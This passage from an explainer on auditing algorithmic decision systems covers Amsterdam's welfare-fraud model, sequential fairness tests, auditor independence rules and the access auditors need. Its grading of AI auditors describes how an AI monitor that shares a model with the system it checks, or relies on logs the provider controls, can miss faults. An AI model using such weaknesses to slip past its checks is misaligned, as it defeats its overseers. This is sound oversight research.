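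A live pilot followed in mid-2023 (April to July according to the city's entry, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

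This is partly because the new applicants differed from the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. It finds the reversal harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the city applied the model to new people, but the city had not reweighted by sex, so this does not explain the switch from men to women well.

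Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 95% confidence interval for a 22% excess among women would run from about 2% fewer wrong flags to 52% more. The interval would be wider if wrong flags were rarer. The reversal appeared for most of the groups tested, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, although those groups overlap.

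Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. This standard requires evidence that the model does not discriminate, which seems right for a system that can send investigators to people's homes. The team wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

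The city went back to its caseworkers, who in its own earlier comparison had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The pilot can't be used to tell whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so there was nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center story, however, describes a person reviewing each application in parallel. The Algorithm Register entry describes staff checking the applications that the model has flagged, which fits the Lighthouse account better. The city could have made a comparison possible by leaving a random share of applications with caseworkers.

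### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Amsterdam's pilot lasted a few months, but an auditor who monitors a system for years will test it many times, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the system is fair and the auditor runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If the auditor instead retests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is lower, roughly 20%, because the tests overlap. It still rises with every test, and an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

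The usual correction is to make each test stricter. With a significance level of 5% ÷ 12, or about 0.42%, the chance of any false alarm in the year stays just under 5%. But stricter tests have less power to detect a real gap. The earlier tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, with 100 of each applying every month. Each monthly test's chance of detecting that gap falls from about 30% to about 8%, and the chance that at least one of the twelve tests detects it is only about 61%. A single test on all 1,200 men and 1,200 women would almost certainly detect it, but the auditor would have to wait until the end of the year.

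### Testing by betting

Sequential tests let an auditor use all the data so far, look as often as desired, and still limit false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, set up the test as a game in which a sceptical auditor bets that the system is unfair. In its simplest form, the auditor does the following:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of decisions, one from each group, choose a bet λ between −½ and ½, using only earlier results. A positive λ is a bet that the system favours the first group. The first bet is zero.
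3. Look at the two decisions, *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, counting 1 for a favourable result and 0 for an unfavourable one. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁).
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm limit α of 5%. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With λ = 0.2, for example, the wealth grows by 20% when the man advances and the woman does not, and shrinks by 20% when the reverse happens. It stays the same when both get the same result.

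If the system is fair, gains and losses balance, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the auditor bets. Because the wealth can never go below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Otherwise the expected wealth would be above 1. This limit covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check after every pair and stop at any time.

If the system is unfair, a good bet makes money. When 50% of men and 40% of women advance, only the man advances in 30% of pairs and only the woman in 20%. The best fixed bet is λ = 0.2, and the wealth then takes about 300 pairs on average to reach 20. The fixed test described earlier needed 387 people per group for an 80% chance of detection. This comparison somewhat overstates betting's advantage, because a real auditor has to learn the best bet. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm called the online Newton step, which adjusts λ after each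 pair.

Small gaps take much longer to detect. The expected number of pairs needed is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap between the two groups' averages. Reducing the gap from ten percentage points to five makes this bound nearly five times larger.

An auditor can also ignore trivial gaps by setting a tolerance ε and splitting the starting money between two games. One is a bet that the first group is ahead by more than ε, and the other is a bet that the second group is. The multipliers become 1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ − ε), and the auditor raises the alarm when either game reaches 2/α, or 40. Detection time now depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, so a ten-point gap with a five-point tolerance takes about as long to detect as a five-point gap with none.

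Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. They used data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Uncorrected permutation tests occasionally detected an unfair model sooner, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The corrected version halved its significance level at every test, which would bring it to about 0.001% by the twelfth, and it was usually slower than betting. In another experiment, the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, as might happen when a supplier updates a model. Betting stayed within its false-alarm limit, while the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

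These were simulations on stored data, and the researchers did not compare betting with other sequential tests. The method is also not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then closes again. If the auditor sees only some of the decisions, the auditor must know how likely each person was to be included, or at least estimate it within known limits. The auditor can't run the test on complaints alone, because people who complain select themselves.

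*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies sequential testing to an auditor who can only query the model. The auditor submits cases from a fixed pool one at a time and tries to decide, in as few queries as possible, whether the gap is within a stated tolerance. If the system also reveals its scores, the auditor can use them, though a test on scores is only a substitute for a test on the yes-or-no decisions. The cases stay the same while the model changes, so a fixed pool suits checks on a supplier's update but would miss a change in who applies.

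### Schedules and triggers

An auditor can check a system on fixed dates, after particular events or continuously. New York City's Local Law 144 uses a yearly schedule. Fixed dates are easy to enforce because anyone can see whether an audit is late, and the organisation can't time the audit to get a better result. But a bias that appears at a random time of year goes unexamined for an average of six months with yearly audits, compared with about six weeks with quarterly ones.

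More frequent audits have less data each time. With 400 male and 400 female applicants a year, a yearly test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap between success rates of 50% and 40%, while each quarterly test has about a 30% chance. But a yearly average can hide a recent change. If the same ten-point gap opens halfway through the year, it averages five points over the full year, and the yearly test also has only about a 30% chance of detecting it. An auditor should at least plot the results by month, even if each month has too little data to test.

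Triggers put the effort where a change is most likely to matter. They depend on someone noticing the change, and different organisations notice different ones:

| Cause of bias | Who usually knows first | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicants | Deployer | A new region, job type or recruitment channel |
| New cut-off | Deployer | Any change in the cut-off or the share selected |
| Selective overrides | Deployer | Different override rates for different groups |
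| Feedback into training data | Whoever retrains the model | Each retraining |
| Supplier's update | Developer | Each new version |

A cluster of complaints is another good reason for an audit, especially if the complaints describe the same problem. The auditor should then test new decisions as well as the ones that prompted the complaints, since an unlucky run of cases will look biased even if the system isn't. A lack of complaints is much less informative, because rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated anyone else, and some won't know that a tool was used.

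Overrides and applicant pools can also drift with no obvious event, so auditing only after known changes is not enough. A sensible arrangement would combine a sequential test on incoming decisions, an immediate check after any known change, and a full audit on a fixed date for problems the sequential test doesn't measure.

### Who can monitor

Amsterdam built and used Smart Check, so the city had the model and the outcomes. With a commercial hiring tool, the developer has the model and its training data, and knows about updates in advance. The employer has the applicants, the cut-off, the overrides and any record of how the people it hired performed. Diakopoulos notes that an auditor may therefore need access to both organisations.

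The deployer is better placed to monitor actual decisions because it has the data on overrides and can see the final result. But a small employer will have too few applicants to learn much. A developer that collects results from 50 such employers could detect a problem common to all of them, but pooling would hide a problem at just one, such as a manager who overrides rejections mostly for men. The developer should therefore keep each employer's results separate as well as combining them. Contracts would need to require deployers to share outcomes with developers, and developers to notify deployers before updates take effect.

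An outsider can sometimes monitor a system without holding personal data. Data-protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned totals of correct and incorrect decisions for eight demographic categories, using three datasets and the model both before and after reweighting. The journalists could then calculate measures that the city had not chosen. But they had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier work. The new figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

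### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties before and after a high-risk system enters the market. Article 43 covers the conformity assessment beforehand. For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and welfare, the provider (normally the developer) assesses its own system without an outside body. Biometric systems are the main exception, and even their providers can assess themselves if they apply the official standards in full.

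AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's assessment procedure, which may involve an outside body. But the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that including high-risk AI in a product does not automatically make an outside assessment compulsory.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A shift in applicants or in staff overrides normally wouldn't count either, because neither modifies the system. The monitoring required by Article 72 is meant to detect these shifts. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data from deployers, and check that the system still complies. Deployers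 must monitor the system in use and tell the provider about relevant problems, and separate articles cover correcting them.

The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes a monitoring plan part of the technical documentation. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties start for hiring and welfare tools. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations, partly because the technical standards were late:

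| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same new dates and notes a grace period for some existing systems. Sources disagree somewhat about monitoring. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, Article 72 has applied to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026, earlier than under the original timetable. The general postponement of high-risk duties may therefore not cover every monitoring duty, so manufacturers of these products may not have until 2028 to comply.

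Neither article requires an independent bias audit of a hiring or welfare tool after release, and a provider could collect plenty of performance data without comparing groups. The amendments make such comparisons easier, because a new Article 4a allows deployers, as well as providers, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The article "does not create any obligation" for deployers to look for bias. It also forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, so an outside auditor would probably have to send tests to the organisation and receive only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

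## What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can influence what the auditor tests or reports. The journalists who examined Amsterdam's Smart Check did not work for the city, but that is unusual. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the auditee hires and pays the auditor. Such an auditor can do honest work, but it has reasons to go easy on its client.

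### How auditors come under pressure

The most obvious pressure on an auditor's independence is that the client pays the fee. An employer that dislikes its audit can hire another firm next year, and the auditor knows it. Suppose each audit earns a firm $20,000 in profit, and a lenient report would keep the client for another five years. Leniency is then worth about $100,000 to the firm, even without a bribe. A ban on fees that depend on the result costs almost nothing, but it doesn't remove the incentive to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. A stronger safeguard is to have a third party choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. That requires an administrator, and the auditee can no longer pick a firm that knows its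 industry. A firm with guaranteed work may also do it carelessly.

Some auditors also sell advice. If a consultancy helps an employer choose the cut-off score for a CV screener and later audits the screener, a bad result will reflect on its own work. The usual safeguard, included in New York City's rules for hiring audits, is to ban auditors from auditing their own work. This leaves fewer auditors to choose from, since the people who understand a type of system best have often built one. It is also hard to say what counts as an auditor's own work, because a useful auditor suggests corrections, and if the employer adopts one, next year's audit will test the auditor's own suggestion. A new Californian law bars auditors from evaluating anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. That would include a paid project to carry out a correction, but probably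 not the suggestion alone.

Individual auditors may also hope for a job with the client, especially when the client is a large AI company. A cooling-off period makes them wait before they can take one. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions, so people who leave a company would also wait before auditing their old colleagues' work. But few people know advanced AI systems well, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. A long wait could exclude some of the best candidates or put them off auditing.

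An auditee can get a good result even from an honest auditor by choosing what the auditor tests. If managers overrule a hiring tool mostly in favour of men, for example, the employer can hide this by limiting the audit to the tool's recommendations. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and to adjust the scope when new issues emerge. However, the cost of an audit with an open scope is hard to predict, and an auditor who runs enough tests will eventually find a disparity by chance. One compromise would be to fix the main tests in advance and let the auditor add others, labelled as exploratory.

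Lastly, a confidentiality clause can prevent an auditor who finds serious bias from telling anyone but the organisation responsible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on this and related problems at the leading AI companies, with more than 100 signatories, including Joy Buolamwini, co-author of the Gender Shades study. The signatories want companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements and let outside evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Companies would have a limited time to redact material, and could do so only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

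Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they would benefit from these terms. That doesn't make them wrong, but a company that expects publicity or a lawsuit may not commission a voluntary audit, and then nobody learns what it would have found. Only a compulsory audit avoids this problem completely.

### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year field experiment on pollution tested the effect of changing who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires certain factories to have regular environmental audits by outside firms. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the report went to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to randomly assign some factories to a reformed system, while the others continued as before.

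The reformed system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians carried out back-checks, in which they measured a random sample of the same pollution sources again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Under the reformed system, auditors reported much more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer factories as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution, even though the legal limits had not changed, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on an accurate report.

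A little arithmetic helps to explain why the parts belong together. Let *G* be what an auditor gains from a false report, *q* the chance of a back-check, and *L* what the auditor loses if the back-check exposes the report. For an auditor who cares only about money, honesty pays when

*q* × *L* > *G*

If *G* is $100,000, as in the lenient firm example, and *q* is 10%, the penalty must exceed $1 million for honesty to be more profitable. Few regulators could impose that on a small firm. With random assignment, a lenient report no longer wins repeat business. Unless the factory pays a bribe, *G* therefore falls close to zero, and a much smaller penalty is enough. The back-checks give an auditor on a fixed fee a reason to take proper measurements. Since the researchers introduced most of these changes together, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

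Back-checks should be easier for AI than for factories. Emissions change from hour to hour, so two honest technicians can get different readings from the same chimney. Two auditors with the same stored decisions and the same formula should get the same impact ratio, and any difference means one of them made a mistake or lied. The second auditor also doesn't have to visit a site. But the auditee must keep the data and the exact version of the model, and give both auditors the same access.

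Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would transfer less well to AI audits. Each pollutant in Gujarat had a legal limit, so the auditor had little choice about what to measure. An auditor of a risk score could report its calibration and leave out its unequal error rates, and a back-check of the arithmetic would confirm the report. Whoever runs a central pool for AI audits would therefore need to set the criterion as well as the fee. Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors, but AI auditing needs specialists. It would also require developers to show confidential information to a firm they did not choose.

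Who receives the report also matters. Gujarat's regulator received every report and could penalise factories, but many AI audits go only to the client. If nobody with authority reads them, changing how auditors are paid could make the reports more honest without making any AI system fairer. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who hires them, but weaker evidence that auditees will then correct the problems auditors find.

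### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors. One requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law, so a bias audit that an employer commissions only for its own information might fall outside the law. A journalist's investigation probably would too, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

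The other law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), creates a higher status for some auditors. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures to suspend or remove them, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. The table compares the two laws with the open letter, which has no legal force.

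| Threat | AB 1405 | SB 813 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | Reasonable fees allowed | Market rates allowed, never conditional on the result | No payment conditional on the findings |
| Auditor reviews its own work | Banned | No specific ban, but the auditor must manage conflicts of interest | No other significant business with the company |
| Auditor takes a job with the auditee | Banned only while working on the audit | No specific rule | No specific rule |
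| Auditee's former staff audit it | 12-month wait if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Auditee suppresses the report | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Evaluators may publish, with limited redactions |

Both laws allow the auditee to choose its auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. SB 813's ban on conditional payments is useful, but an auditor can have a strong reason to be lenient even without such payments, as the example of the $100,000 client shows.

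An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law drops that restriction and keeps a 12-month wait only for people moving from the auditee to the auditor. This seems the wrong choice if the legislators could keep only one, because a future employer can reward an auditor and a past one usually can't. But the dropped restriction would have limited auditors' careers for a year after they finished the work, which is a real drawback in a small profession.

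The law's protection for whistleblowers is narrow. An auditing firm can't stop its employees from reporting the firm's own breaches of the law to the state, or punish them for doing so. That would protect an employee who reports that the firm audited a tool it had built, but it wouldn't clearly protect one who finds that a client's tool is biased and wants to tell the public.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards of independence if they follow their profession's own rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate regulation, and accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest. But staying independent of a client takes a different skill from choosing whether to compare false positive rates or selection rates. The accountants' code also requires competence, so a firm that can't make that choice would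 need to hire someone who can.

Neither law requires a developer or deployer to have an audit. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that under an early draft, if a certified AI system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in such a case but does not settle it. The earlier version would have given more companies a reason to get an audit, but it would also have made a favourable report much more valuable and so increased the temptation to find a lenient auditor.

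### Certification bodies and the White House accord

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 applies to the bodies that certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing or using AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite the standard's impartiality requirements and note that, like the professional codes, it deals with independence from personal and financial ties. A company could hold a valid certificate for its procedures without anyone having compared selection rates between groups, so an employer shouldn't accept one as a substitute for a bias audit.

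The US government has taken a less formal approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The committee is useful because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work is being audited.

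Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements. Even so, the criticism is specific, and no supporter's account of the accord seems to answer it.

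According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The minimum internal standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has settled the standards its controls should meet, which gives the company some influence over the test.

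The pledges are voluntary, though Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding. The accord has little to do with bias so far. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and the risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is the wrong test for bias, because the hospital risk score would have passed it.

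### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies on US stock markets. The government would approve the new body's standards, but the body would be private so that it could keep up with the technology. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

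Such a body could run the back-checks that a client has no reason to buy. For example, it could have a second firm repeat one in ten audits, chosen at random, from the stored data. Auditees would still choose and pay their auditors, which is why Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on other ways to fund audits. The public assessments would also have part of this problem, because AI companies are among their suggested funders.

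Their paper is about the most advanced AI developers and mostly covers risks other than bias. The safeguards would suit a hiring tool equally well, but they might be too expensive. A company that spends billions on training a model can easily pay for several teams of auditors, while an employer with 200 applicants a year can't.

### Grading independence

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grades instead, because AI has created two further ways for an audit to depend on the auditee. The auditor may use the same AI model as the auditee and share its blind spots, or may rely on records that the auditee could have altered. Their scheme grades the party, the technical "substrate" and the evidence separately:

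| Grade | Party | Technical substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Different version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
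| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware or a similar method, which the provider can't fabricate |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for party, but the audit gets 0 overall if that auditor runs the auditee's own model on the auditee's own account of events.

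The argument for grading the substrate is mathematical. Suppose that an AI system and an AI auditor each miss a fraction *p* of all faults, and that their misses have a correlation of ρ. Then

chance that both miss a fault = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 10% and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% of faults. If the correlation is 0.44, both miss about 5%. The auditor then catches only half of the faults that the system missed, instead of 90% of them. Adding more AI auditors helps less than one might expect, because *n* auditors with correlation ρ are worth only

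*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander got the figure of 0.44 from an earlier study in which nine AI judges, from seven model families, were worth about two independent votes. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may be different for audits.

Independence matters in bias tests where one AI model grades another. When Anthropic tests Claude for political bias, a Claude model compares the answers. Under this scheme, the test could score no more than 1 for party and 1 for substrate. If both models treat the same slanted answer as neutral, the test won't detect it, however many pairs of prompts it includes. Having people grade a random sample of the answers would be a simple check, although people share blind spots too.

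Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how often different audits would find and report a fault that the system had missed. Their example is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices, with four types of fault:

| Auditor | Grades (party, substrate, evidence) | Average across fault types | Worst fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team using the same model family and the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
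| Outside firm using the same model family and witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team with independent technology and secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm with independent technology and secure records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor with independent technology and secure records | 3, 3, 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The table suggests that an internal team with good tools can do better than an outside firm with the wrong ones. But its percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. The researchers assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and their results imply rates of 90% for an outside firm that the auditee pays and 100% for a regulator's auditor. They therefore assume the benefit of an outside party. If AI auditors behave like the Gujarat auditors, 90% is too high for a firm whose client can replace it.

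The rule that the lowest grade counts is also cruder than it looks, because the lowest grade doesn't always mark the greatest weakness. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own figures, a grade of 1 for party means a 60% chance that the auditor reports a fault, while a grade of 2 for substrate means about a 51% chance that the auditor catches it. They acknowledge this problem, and add that splitting one grade into two could change an audit's result without any change to the audit.

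They designed the scheme for agents, and suggest that a tool that only scores applications for a person to decide on needs just a conventional audit. The question about evidence still matters for such a tool. Suppose an employer hires an outside firm to calculate impact ratios from a spreadsheet the employer prepared. The firm would get 2 for party. The calculation uses no AI, so shared blind spots between models don't arise. But the employer could have left some rejected applicants out of the spreadsheet, so the evidence would get 1 at best, and so would the audit. Taking the records directly from the hiring software might raise that grade, but paying the firm from a central pool would not.

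### Are registries premature?

The main argument against a state registry of auditors is that it comes too early. An official list implies that somebody knows what a competent AI audit looks like, but there is no agreed standard. AB 1405 supports this argument by directing auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor could register, use a poor method and print a state registration number on its advertisements. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may not read it.

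An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law leaves out the commission. Instead, it requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

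Cost is another objection. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the scheme still cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors registered, the agency would have to charge each one $50,000 a year to recover the full cost. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not register, leaving auditees with fewer auditors to choose from. The agency could avoid this by charging less and covering the rest from other state funds, if the legislature agreed.

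Rules on independence don't have to wait for technical standards, because nobody needs to agree on a fairness measure to see that a firm shouldn't audit its own software. A registry would also collect information that is now hard to find, including who performs these audits, which standards they use and who has complained about them. The criteria under SB 813 are due a year before registration becomes compulsory, which leaves some time to agree on a method. But if there is still none by 2029, a registered auditor could follow every rule on independence and choose whichever measure gives the client the best result. Similarly, Ghanem and Al-Bander say that under their own scheme, a high grade on a badly designed audit means only "well-attested irrelevance".

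### Do insiders make better auditors?

Internal auditors know the system better than outside auditors do, so they have a better idea of where to look. An outsider with three weeks and a list of approved questions may never discover that managers overrule the tool, which an employee might hear from colleagues. Requiring outside audits could do harm if a company paid for them by cutting its internal team.

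An internal auditor may know about a problem but not be free to report it. One who finds bias just before a launch has to tell the people who decide on promotions and budgets. Internal auditors can also overlook a problem because it is familiar, such as a badly chosen prediction target that the whole industry uses.

Companies can combine internal and outside testing, and the White House accord calls for both. The internal team could run most of the tests and keep the records, while an outsider repeats a random sample of the tests and adds a few that the company did not suggest. This costs less than a complete outside audit and uses what the insiders know. It works only if the outsider picks the sample and can take disagreements to the board without the internal team's permission.

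## What must an auditor see, and what must the report record?

Even an independent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if it sees too little of the system. How much it needs to see depends on the question. An auditor can submit pairs of test CVs to learn whether a CV screener reacts to a woman's name. But it needs the managers' decisions to learn whether they overrule the screener more often for men, because test CVs only show how the screener behaves.

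### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three main levels of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates for each input). *Outside-the-box* access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

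People also use "grey-box" access to mean different things. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and configuration without any internals, which is what a company typically has when it uses someone else's model. An auditor should therefore list what it received instead of labelling its access white-, grey- or black-box.

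The table splits the surrounding material in two, because the developer usually holds one part and the deployer the other.

| Access | Bias questions it can answer | Bias questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does changing a name or a career break change the result? Does a new version treat the same test cases differently? | Do real applicants from different groups get different results? Why did the developer build the model this way? |
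| Model internals | Does the model pick up race or sex when the input doesn't mention it, and does this affect its output? | How many real people does this affect? |
| Training data and development records | Does the data leave out a group? Who chose the target, and what else did they consider? | How does the finished model behave? |
| Decision logs and policies | What are the selection rates? Do staff overrule the tool more for one group? | How would the tool treat people who haven't applied yet? |

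Hardly anyone has all four. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

Cen and Alur argue that query access should be the minimum. Two models trained on the same data, or by the same procedure, can behave differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves. Development records are better for finding out why it behaves that way. Around 2017, for example, one formula in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read the formula could have asked about that weighting at the start.

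Queries alone can't produce the impact ratio for an employer's real applicants, because that ratio depends on who applies, where the employer sets the cut-off and what the managers do afterwards. If an auditor invents 1,000 applicants, the resulting ratio describes only them. Queries also couldn't have exposed the bias in the hospital risk score, since the researchers needed medical records to see that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

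An auditor who has real applications to resubmit can use queries to pick out individual decisions for review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race and similar details set to those of the favoured group. If the decision changes, a person should review it. On US census data, with a high income standing in for a job offer, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. That comparison favours the method, because Barach defines "harmed" by the same rescoring. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor doesn't list.

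### What the internals add

Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests and still have biased reasoning. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, developed a way to look for this in language models:

1. Collect texts that range from strongly masculine to strongly feminine, and find the direction in the model's activations that separates them.
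2. Give the model a task, such as rating a loan applicant, with the applicant's sex removed.
3. Push the activations along that direction in small steps, and record how the answer changes.
4. Fit a straight line to the answers. Its slope is the sensitivity score, and a score near zero means that sex has little effect.

In a credit task, the model Llama 3.1 rated men and women within 1% of each other when the researchers changed only the stated sex. On the internal test, the sensitivity score for "bad credit" was 5% higher for men. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, gave verdicts in a mock trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. It convicted speakers of African American English about 3 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Its sensitivity to race on the internal test was about 20.

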